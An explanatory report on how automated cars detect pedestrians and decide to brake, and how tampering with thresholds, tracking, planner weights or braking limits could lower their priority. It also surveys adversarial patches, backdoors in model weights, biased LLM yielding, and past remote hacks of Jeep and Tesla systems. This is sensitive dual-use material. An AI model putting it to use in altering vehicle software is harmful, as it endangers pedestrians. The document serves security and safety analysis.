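# Tampering with self-driving software to change how it treats pedestrians: ways in, safeguards and the record

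## How an automated car detects people and decides how to drive

An automated car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Onboard computers use sensor data to work out what surrounds the car and where it should go next, then send commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Such cars already carry passengers in large numbers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State regulators' data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

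Altering this software could change how the car treats pedestrians. Pedestrian priority, or how cautiously a car behaves around people, depends on several factors rather than a single setting. These are the confidence level required to treat a shape as real, the label the software gives it, the path it predicts, the penalty it assigns to passing close to someone, and its rules for braking.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

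The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the software assists, for example by holding the lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to an SAE chart (2022). From Level 3 upwards, the software drives, though a Level 3 system may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system never asks this, but it works only in set areas and conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4.

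The automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. SAE (2021) noted that Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 feature. Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle an entire journey, but the driver must watch throughout and be ready to intervene. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, expect several other manufacturers to sell similar systems from 2026. If someone tampers with a supervised car, the driver may still brake in time. A driverless car has no one to do this, so any backup has to be another engineered safeguard.

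### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The crash did not involve tampering, but it shows the steps between sensing and braking in unusual detail. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software treated her in the 5.6 seconds before impact.

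The car's three main kinds of sensor were lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, radar, which does the same with radio waves, and cameras. Uber had fitted one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures precise three-dimensional shape, cameras can read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Tesla relies on cameras alone.

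Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. In the first step, detection, a neural network draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020, *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*). In Tempe, radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the label switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but was never "pedestrian".

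Single frames are noisy, so a tracker links them over time. For every known object it predicts where the box should be in the next frame, then pairs new boxes with predicted ones by their overlap (the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). A standard method called a Kalman filter blends prediction and measurement. In its simplest form:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

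K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. After several frames, the tracker has an estimate of the object's speed and heading. Uber's software discarded this history whenever the object's label changed. Each time it relabelled a woman who was walking steadily towards the car's lane, the software treated her as a new object with no known motion.

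The software next predicts where each object will go. Uber's software did this by assigning each object a goal typical of its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally be given the goal of continuing along that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and was treated as stationary. So for about four seconds the software predicted that the woman would either stand still or travel along the lane beside the car, and neither path crossed the car's route. If the label had stayed at "pedestrian", the software could have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross.

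The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, usually by comparing penalty scores for candidate paths. Jha and colleagues define a car's safety margin as δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the farthest the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. Uber capped automated braking at 7 m/s² and limited how fast braking could build up. Under those limits, a car at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The test car was 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go, so it had about 30 metres to spare, but the software predicted that the pedestrian's path would leave the car's lane clear, and the car did not brake for her. When the software placed her fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained.

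The last stage is braking. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, as it always was while Uber's system was driving. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

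Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe. These ordinary revisions gave pedestrians higher priority without changing anything an engineer would call the value of a person. A hostile revision could lower that priority in the same indirect way.

### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

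Uber's car used separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this modular design as the dominant approach for more than two decades. Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms, further divide perception into detection, tracking and prediction, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software. Engineers can inspect or replace one module at a time, but the design's weakness is that nobody can write rules for every situation a car will meet on the street.

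An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. The network's behaviour depends on its model weights, the numbers it learned in training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two common training stages. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers, then practises rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and earns rewards for safe outcomes. They report that Tesla switched to this design in 2024, when version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Such a network learns caution around pedestrians from examples and rewards, so engineers can't point to a specific line of code that contains it.

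The two designs are more alike in practice than their labels suggest. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes "end-to-end" as an overloaded term and argues that such systems keep internal structure, differing mainly in that all of it is trained towards the final driving behaviour. For example, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained as a whole but still produces an explicit list of objects along the way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* compares the two companies' systems directly.

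Waymo's cars also run a safety monitor, a system separate from the main driving software. It checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. The monitor is also a reason to keep the list of objects, since it needs something definite to check. Both accounts come from Waymo, and neither includes a figure for how often the monitor blocks a path.

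### The car's computers and how they connect

Driving software runs on one part of a larger network. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026), a literature review, cautions against thinking of a car as a single computer. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) counts around 100 control units in a conventional car, each a small computer that runs one function, such as the brakes or locks. Many of them exchange messages over the CAN bus, shared wiring that carries every message to every connected unit. Traditionally, the bus does not verify who sent a message, so a brake unit cannot distinguish a genuine command from a forged one.

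Perception and planning need far more computing power, and they run on a driving computer. Newer designs use a computer of this kind as the central computer for the whole car. A few controllers, each covering a physical zone such as the front or rear, gather data from nearby sensors and send it on over Ethernet, which can carry up to 10 gigabits per second, compared with about 5 megabits for CAN. Sghaier and colleagues point out that when many functions share the same software layers, as they do in this arrangement, one flaw can compromise several of them at once.

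Two parts of the car are exposed to the outside. The telematics unit holds the mobile data connection to the manufacturer's cloud servers. The infotainment system runs the screen, the audio and often apps from other companies. A control unit called the gateway filters messages between these parts and the driving functions. Most car designs have a central gateway, according to *Smart Car Privacy* (2025). *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (2026), a study of how to verify such networks, simplifies the layout to a chain of four parts: the maker's server, the telematics unit, the gateway, and an inner zone that contains the driving system.

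Suppliers typically write the software for over-the-air updates. The manufacturer integrates it and uploads the updates to its servers, and cars download them from there by radio link. A digital signature should prove that nobody altered an update on the way.

### What an attacker could alter, and who might do it

A driving computer's behaviour depends on its program code, settings and model weights. The code contains the logic, such as Uber's rule that erased an object's history when the object got a new label. Settings are numbers that the code reads, and a typical one is a cap on braking force. Model weights determine how a neural network interprets its input, including whether it labels a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian. An altered setting may be a single changed number that a reviewer can compare with the approved one. Altered weights are much harder to judge by eye because no individual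 weight has a readable meaning. Training can also leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

Official rules cover software and configuration parameters more plainly than trained models. UN Regulation No. 155, which governs cybersecurity in vehicle type approval, has an annex of threats that manufacturers must consider. The annex lists fabricated software for the vehicle's control system and falsified configuration parameters for key functions such as braking. It does not mention trained models, though a broad reading of "software" would include them.

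The same annex gives a fair picture of the people involved. It presents owners mainly as victims tricked into loading malicious software, but an owner also has physical access to the car and may modify it on purpose. Outside intruders have to find a way in through the maker's servers, a wireless connection or a port in the cabin. Insiders already have access, and the annex lists abuse of privileges by staff. Jha and colleagues write that an attacker could obtain a driving system's source code through a rogue employee. Suppliers can build a weakness into a part before the car is assembled, and Jha and colleagues note that hundreds of vendors contribute components to a single vehicle.

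The annex does not list states separately. A state could use any of these routes, with more money and patience than most intruders. It may also have legal power over a manufacturer or supplier on its territory.

### Fooling a car without touching its software

An attacker can also manipulate what the sensors pick up, without changing the software. One method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to push a neural network towards a wrong label. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid such a pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians, aiming to make a car halt for a stop sign that did not exist. They computed the pattern on a different detector from the car's and relied on the car's detector making the same error. With two pedestrians, each shirt carried half of the picture, and the halves lined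 up from the camera's viewpoint.

The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement. The table gives the number of runs in which the car stopped completely for a sign that was not there.

| Shirts | One pedestrian, moving | Two pedestrians, moving with the car | One or two, standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Plain camellia picture | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
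| Unmarked | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Moving in a pair clearly helped. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap as large as five against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence for the patch itself is much weaker, because the plain flower stopped the car three times, and a gap of five against three would arise by chance about 65% of the time. The choice of driving system also matters. The researchers tried 27 and kept SimLingo, the only one that reliably obeyed stop signs. It uses only cameras, so it had no lidar data to check the false sign against.

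Even so, one person wearing the patch never stopped the car, although the model reported stop signs more often than pedestrians in those runs. Jha and colleagues had already explained that such errors tend to fade because tracking smooths out a mistake that lasts a few frames, and a second type of sensor can outweigh the first. Two people keeping pace with the car held the patch in view for longer, which led to an unneeded stop. Such a stop can be dangerous in traffic but is not a loss of caution. Less reassuringly, SimLingo reported pedestrians only 1.6 times per run on average when the moving pair wore the patch, against 4.6 times when their shirts were unmarked.

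This trick works only while the wearers are in front of one car. Altered software stays in the car and needs nobody at the roadside, and if it arrives through the manufacturer's update servers, it can reach every vehicle that installs it. But the attacker first has to get it onto the driving computer, which is difficult.

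## Where driving software sets the priority given to pedestrians

Someone who gained access to the driving computer could lower the priority given to pedestrians at any of several stages, from the detection threshold to the limits on braking. Each stage relies mainly on the output of the one before it, so a loss of caution early on is difficult to correct later.

### How sure the car must be before it brakes

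An automatic brake can go wrong by stopping the car for nothing or by failing to stop it for a person. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, C_false the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the cost of not braking for someone who is there. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the stop is needless only when nobody is there. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The car should therefore brake when

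p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake once its confidence that someone is there reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold should be 10%. Any braking threshold therefore implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it. A threshold of 50% implies that hitting a person is no worse than stopping needlessly.

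Needless emergency stops can put a car's occupants at risk. Witmer, Kidd and Graci (2026), in *Characterization of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Acceleration in Modern Light Vehicles*, analysed 8,008 test runs with cars from model years 2018 to 2023. When the cars avoided the dummy, deceleration peaked at about 0.9 to 1.0 g, close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. *Examining the Full Safety Picture of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, a summary of this work from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, adds that such stops shift people in their seats and could make a seat belt less effective if a crash follows. Engineers therefore have ordinary reasons to raise the threshold for braking, and a high threshold is not in itself a sign of tampering.

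The rule requires p to be a true probability, but a detector's confidence score may not be one. Objects that score 0.3 may turn out to be people much more or less often than 30% of the time. The detection threshold also removes doubtful objects from the list before the planner can weigh them in deciding whether to brake.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues measured the effect of this removal. They ran eight detectors on street photographs showing 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and counted how many each detector missed at four thresholds. The table shows three of the eight detectors. YOLOv12-S is a general object detector, and the other two were trained on pedestrian images.

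| Share of pedestrians missed | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

With no threshold, YOLOv12-S missed 6% of the people, so most of those it missed at 0.75 were people the network had detected but the threshold discarded. Cascade R-CNN gave its correct detections higher scores and lost far fewer. The same change to the threshold would therefore do much more harm in some cars than in others. It would also affect some people in a car's view more than others. YOLOv12-S missed people seen side-on, as someone crossing the road usually appears, more often than people seen from behind. This gap grew from 1.1 percentage points at a threshold of zero to 7.7 points at 0.75.

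### Labels, memory and predicted paths

A moving car gets many chances to detect the same person, so it matters how long its tracker keeps an object that the detector has missed. Trackers usually drop an object after a set number of frames without a matching detection. If that number is three and the detector misses a person in 20% of frames at random, it will miss the person in three given frames in a row 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). At a miss rate of 62%, the figure is 24%. Real misses cluster, because someone half hidden behind a parked van stays half hidden for many frames, so 0.8% is too low. Keeping missed objects for longer would help, but the car would then also steer around objects that had already gone. In their malware experiments, Jha and colleagues found the perception software of the Apollo platform less robust for people than for vehicles, so pedestrians may be more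 at risk of being dropped.

The label that driving software gives an object determines which assumptions it applies to the object's movement. Uber's test car in Tempe never labelled the woman it hit as a pedestrian, but the right label would have solved only part of the problem. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it would have had only her observed speed to predict her path. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber added mid-block crossing to the possible goals for pedestrians.

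*VLM-VPI* (2026) describes current systems as applying the same prediction and response to everyone near the car, although children move less predictably and accept shorter gaps in traffic, and older people take longer to decide and to cross. It also notes that software brakes needlessly when it cannot detect that a pedestrian has decided to wait. Frequent needless braking tempts engineers to raise thresholds.

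### What the planner charges for passing close

Many planners leave risk to people implicit in rules about clearance and speed. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote it into the cost of each candidate path. They define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm rises with Δv, the change in speed that the collision forces on road user A when A meets B:

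Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,800 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 70 kg pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

Curves fitted to US crash records then convert Δv into harm, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. A pedestrian labelled as a vehicle would therefore get the wrong curve. The team deliberately left out age, gender and other personal features.

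The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It goes back to such paths only when it has no others, and then minimises risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed. In normal driving it picks the path with the lowest total:

J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E measures how unequally the path spreads risk among them, and J_M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Somebody has to choose each weight, w.

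Modest changes in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding speed past a pedestrian carries a penalty of 0.020 for risk, while slowing down carries 0.002 for risk plus 0.010 for lost time. The car slows down because that option has the lower total, 0.012. Halving the weight on risk changes the totals to 0.010 for holding speed and 0.011 for slowing down, so the car no longer slows.

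The responsibility term is the most contestable part of the design. It gives less weight, though never zero, to someone who steps out illegally, partly to discourage people from walking in front of cars they know will stop. But the woman in Tempe crossed illegally, as do many children who run after a ball. Geisslinger and his co-authors concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

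In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left pedestrians and cyclists with clearly less risk than the selfish one did, and the car's occupants with slightly more. Pedestrians and cyclists still carried more risk than the car. The accident results were less conclusive, because there were few accidents and total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

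*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can be set to count the risk that others pose to the car (egoistic), the risk that the car poses to others (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). In a collision with a pedestrian, the egoistic risk is close to zero because the car's speed hardly changes. Switching the planner from collective to egoistic would therefore remove most of a pedestrian's protection without changing any setting that mentions pedestrians.

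### Distance, delay and the limits on braking

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 7 m/s², it travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking (13.9² / (2 × 7)), a total of about 21 metres. Recognising a person one second late adds 14 metres. The car would then cover 20.8 metres before the brakes took hold, so it would still be moving at almost 50 km/h when it hit someone standing 21 metres away.

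The Tempe crash shows how much limits on braking can also matter. Uber's software let deceleration build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its cap of 7 m/s². When the software judged that the woman was in the car's path, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. If the car had started braking then, under those limits but without the software's one-second pause, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast. By the same arithmetic, that rate would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph without the pause. Most of that gain depends on making both changes, because with the pause the brakes would have had only 0.2 seconds to act.

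Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have done more than both changes together. Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which identified her from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid her. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking in 20 variations of her movements. It avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's software had switched that system off because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The engineers solved both problems after the crash.

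The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including its handling of people crossing mid-block. After removing the pause it had added to guard against false alarms, Uber reported no increase in them at test speeds of up to 25 mph. The combined settings had left the pedestrian with almost no protection from the software, although nobody had meant to lower the priority given to pedestrians.

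### People whom detectors miss more often

Pedestrian priority also differs from person to person, though no one chose this. An early audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger audit of eight neural-network detectors on four sets of street photographs. The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. Average differences were small for gender (about 1.2 percentage points) and skin tone (about 0.4).

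Better detectors still missed children more often than adults. Cascade RCNN missed 26.6% of children but only 5.1% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason is size, since children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small objects. Miss rates were higher at night, averaging 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the figure for children is uncertain because the main night dataset included only 68 of them. These were also research detectors working on single photographs, and a robotaxi with lidar and tracking should do better.

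Tests of whole cars have found similar results, though they cover driver assistance rather than driverless cars. When the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested pedestrian braking in 2019, cars hit the child dummy in 89% of runs, as Business Insider reported. Newer systems are better, but Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that the latest ones still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark in AAA's tests. High-visibility clothing sometimes helped and sometimes stopped the car from detecting the dummy at all, according to the AASHTO Journal.

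The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose ratings many US buyers consult, does include a test with a child who runs out from behind parked vehicles. But IIHS's *Front crash prevention* specifies daylight for that test, and darkness only for adults. A car can earn a good rating without being tested with a child at night, where Li and colleagues measured the highest miss rates.

Newer work has mostly shown how little anyone can measure with existing datasets. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that traditional datasets have no age labels. *PMMA* (2026) notes that public datasets group people who use mobility aids under "pedestrians", and offers a dataset that identifies them separately. An engineer can't check whether an update has made a car worse at detecting wheelchair users without test images that identify them.

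Some experimental systems hand driving decisions to general-purpose language models, which can discriminate between pedestrians even after detecting them correctly. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote 3,157 traffic scenes as text and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% when it said the pedestrian was female, and 10% when it said the pedestrian was paralysed. Larger size seemed to help, as most of the differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The study tested only small or older models on written scenes, with no car involved. The bias was somewhere in the model's weights rather than in a rule written by a programmer, and finding it took a test that varied the pedestrian.

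### Who may choose the settings

One option is to let owners choose weights like those in Geisslinger's planner. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would range from altruistic, where the car favours people outside it, through impartial, to egoistic, where it favours its passengers. The advantage is that the person who benefits from the choice would also be responsible for it, morally and perhaps legally.

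Gogoll and Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting instead. They reason that letting owners choose creates a prisoner's dilemma. All road users would be safer if every car minimised total harm, but each owner gains a little by choosing a selfish setting, and if most do, everyone is worse off. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers do have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. They still want to give users some choice, within limits that society agrees on.

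Pedestrians have the strongest objection to a knob that lets owners set this priority, because they bear the result of a setting they did not choose and have no equivalent control themselves. The knob also creates a security risk, since an intruder who gains an owner's access could use it to change the setting. If the setting were mandatory, any departure from the approved value would be suspicious.

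Germany has gone furthest in limiting how driving software may choose between people. In 2017 its transport ministry's ethics commission published 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. One rule, as the Australian research centre iMOVE summarises it, forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Another accepts automated driving only if conceivable attacks, including manipulation of the computer systems, would not do enough harm to permanently destroy public trust in road traffic. That August, the federal government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 required an accident-avoidance system that does not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics.

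The rule on personal features covers only unavoidable accidents, so it does not obviously stop a car from slowing down more for children near a school, as *VLM-VPI* proposes. It also does not address a detector that misses more children than adults, although the outcome for a child may be the same as if the car had followed a forbidden preference.

### What would show on the road

Excessive caution is easy to notice because a car that brakes for shadows annoys its passengers on the first trip and holds up traffic. A broad loss of caution would also be noticed fairly soon. Robotaxis meet people at crossings all day, so a fleet that began to pass them closely or stopped giving way would draw complaints and leave a pattern in the company's data.

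Faults that need an unusual combination of events are much harder to detect. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The erased history, the missing goal and the slow braking were in the software, but they became fatal only when a person crossed outside a crosswalk, the software kept changing her label and the operator was looking down.

A clean record gives little assurance that a fault won't occur. By a standard statistical rule, if a fault has not appeared in n independent trips, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. After 50,000 clean trips, a fault could still occur once in about 17,000 trips. At the 1.5 million driverless rides that California recorded in September 2026, that would mean up to 90 occurrences a month.

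Averages can also hide a fault. Children made up 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled. If Cascade RCNN's miss rate for children doubled to 53%, its overall miss rate would rise by less than one percentage point, which a reviewer could easily mistake for noise. Separate results for children, for darkness and for people away from crosswalks would reveal the change. Behaviour deliberately tied to a rare trigger is even harder to detect, because the trigger may not appear in any of those categories.

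## Routes from outside the car to the driving computer

To change how a car treats pedestrians, an intruder needs access to the driving computer and must understand its software well enough to know what to alter. Security researchers have gained full remote access to a Tesla's driver-assistance computer through flaws that the company has since fixed. Demonstrations on other cars mostly reached only the locks, the engine or the steering. None of this work altered how a car's software detects people or responds to them.

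### The barriers in between

An intruder usually starts at a part of the car that accepts outside data, such as the telematics unit or the infotainment system. A flaw there may let them run their own program, but often with few privileges, because the operating system confines programs such as web browsers to a small part of the machine. The intruder then needs a second flaw to take over the whole unit.

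The gateway comes next and should let only a limited set of messages through. A forged message that gets through may still have no effect, because the control unit that receives it can check a running counter, refuse certain commands when the car is moving fast, or reject a command that conflicts with one from another unit.

The driving computer is separate from the infotainment system and often has few outside connections. Someone who controls the infotainment system may be able to track the car or record conversations in it, but the software that recognises pedestrians runs on the driving computer.

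A forged steering command moves the wheels regardless of what the driving software has decided, but it doesn't change the software's detection thresholds, predictions or planning costs. To make a lasting reduction in the priority given to pedestrians, an intruder has to alter the code, settings or model weights on the driving computer.

### Company servers and owner accounts

An intruder who gets into a manufacturer's servers doesn't need to be near a car and may be able to reach many at once. Researchers quoted in Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (2026) warn that the security gaps have moved from the car's computers to the apps and cloud services it uses.

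In most of these cases the intruder gains roughly the powers of an owner's phone app. *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (Eaton, 2025) describes two flaws in a carmaker's dealer platform that made it possible to create a national administrator account. According to CyberInsider, the flaws let an intruder unlock cars remotely, and the carmaker fixed them within a week of hearing about them in February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reported another case, since patched, in which hackers could unlock the doors and start the engines of every internet-connected car from two major manufacturers. Unlocking and starting a car does not change how it drives around people.

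Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes the security company's remote audit of one unnamed manufacturer's cars. The researchers found a flaw in a contractor's public web application and guessed some weak passwords. The contractor's records led them to the servers that manage the manufacturer's telematics units. They used the servers' firmware update command to load modified firmware onto a telematics unit, and from there reached the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving, and that the weakness exposed all of the manufacturer's connected cars.

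The researchers reported no change to driver assistance or to the treatment of pedestrians. But an attacker could use the same route against a driving computer that accepted modified software as readily as this telematics unit did. Kaspersky advised the manufacturer to make its telematics units check that commands are authentic.

### The Jeep Cherokee and the mobile network

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that forged CAN messages could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics objected that the attack needed physical access, and that anyone who could plug into a car could just as well cut a cable. The same groups responded in 2011 with remote attacks, but did not name the car or publish the details.

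For *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Valasek and Miller compared many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had a large number of outside connections, a simple internal network and advanced driver-assistance features. They entered through the infotainment system's mobile data connection, which they could reach from anywhere on the carrier's US network.

Taking control of the Jeep's infotainment system did not let the two researchers send their own CAN messages. They had expected it to, because the system was wired to both of the car's CAN buses, but a separate chip handled the messages and they had to replace its firmware first.

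Even then, the car's speed limited what they could do. They could work the door locks and turn signals and falsify the engine-speed display at any speed. They could stop the engine, disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel only at about 5 to 10 mph, according to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint warning from the FBI and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. These actions relied on diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics and which most control units ignore at higher speeds.

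One of Valasek and Miller's tests bears more closely on pedestrians because it involved the Jeep's automatic braking for objects ahead. They tried to trigger this braking with forged messages. On a Toyota Prius they had tested earlier, the brake unit acted on whichever message arrived more often, forged or genuine. The Jeep's brake unit detected the contradiction and switched off collision prevention. That stopped an intruder from forcing an emergency stop, but it also left the driver without automatic braking. The researchers had not altered the software that recognised obstacles, and a driver could still brake. In a driverless car, switching off a safeguard after conflicting messages would be safe only if the car then brought itself to a stop.

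Valasek and Miller first reported a flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company released a patch on July 16, 2015, after which the car refused incoming network connections. On July 24 the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked the traffic the attack used, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The FBI notes that the recall was still necessary because the carrier's block did not stop short-range attacks. Owners had to install the fix from a USB drive or take the car to a dealer.

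### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked Tesla cars repeatedly between 2016 and 2019 and got closer to the driving software each time.

*Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes their 2016 attack on a Tesla Model S. They entered the car over Wi-Fi or the mobile network through flaws in its web browser, took over the infotainment system and then the gateway, and sent forged CAN messages while the car was parked and while it was moving. They did not reach Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla responded within ten days with an over-the-air update, which spared owners a trip to the dealer (Fortune, 2016), and began to require signed firmware.

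The team repeated the attack in 2017. Tesla had by then updated the infotainment system's operating system and fixed almost all of its well-known flaws, so the researchers had to find a new one. *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that they again took over the gateway by getting round its new signature check. On a Model X they also moved from the infotainment system to the Autopilot computer, through a flaw in the program that installs its updates. They found this step hard because the Autopilot computer had so few connections to the outside.

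The flaw gave the researchers full control of the driving computer, which they believed nobody had shown in public before. To demonstrate altered behaviour, they rewrote the firmware of other control units to run a new version of the Model X's built-in light and door show. They did not use their control of the driving computer to change how the car drove. Tesla fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

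Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined what someone with full control of the Autopilot computer could do with it. Sending false steering commands failed because the car checked each message's counter and timestamp and used a second bus as a cross-check. The researchers could steer a Model S with a wireless gamepad only after they altered the running program that produced the genuine commands.

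The researchers' control over the steering depended on the driving mode. It was unlimited when the car was parked, and at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. Just after the driver shifted from reverse to drive, the car accepted their commands at speeds up to about 8 km/h, apparently because it treated the manoeuvre as automatic parking. They say they could also affect the steering with cruise control off, but give little detail.

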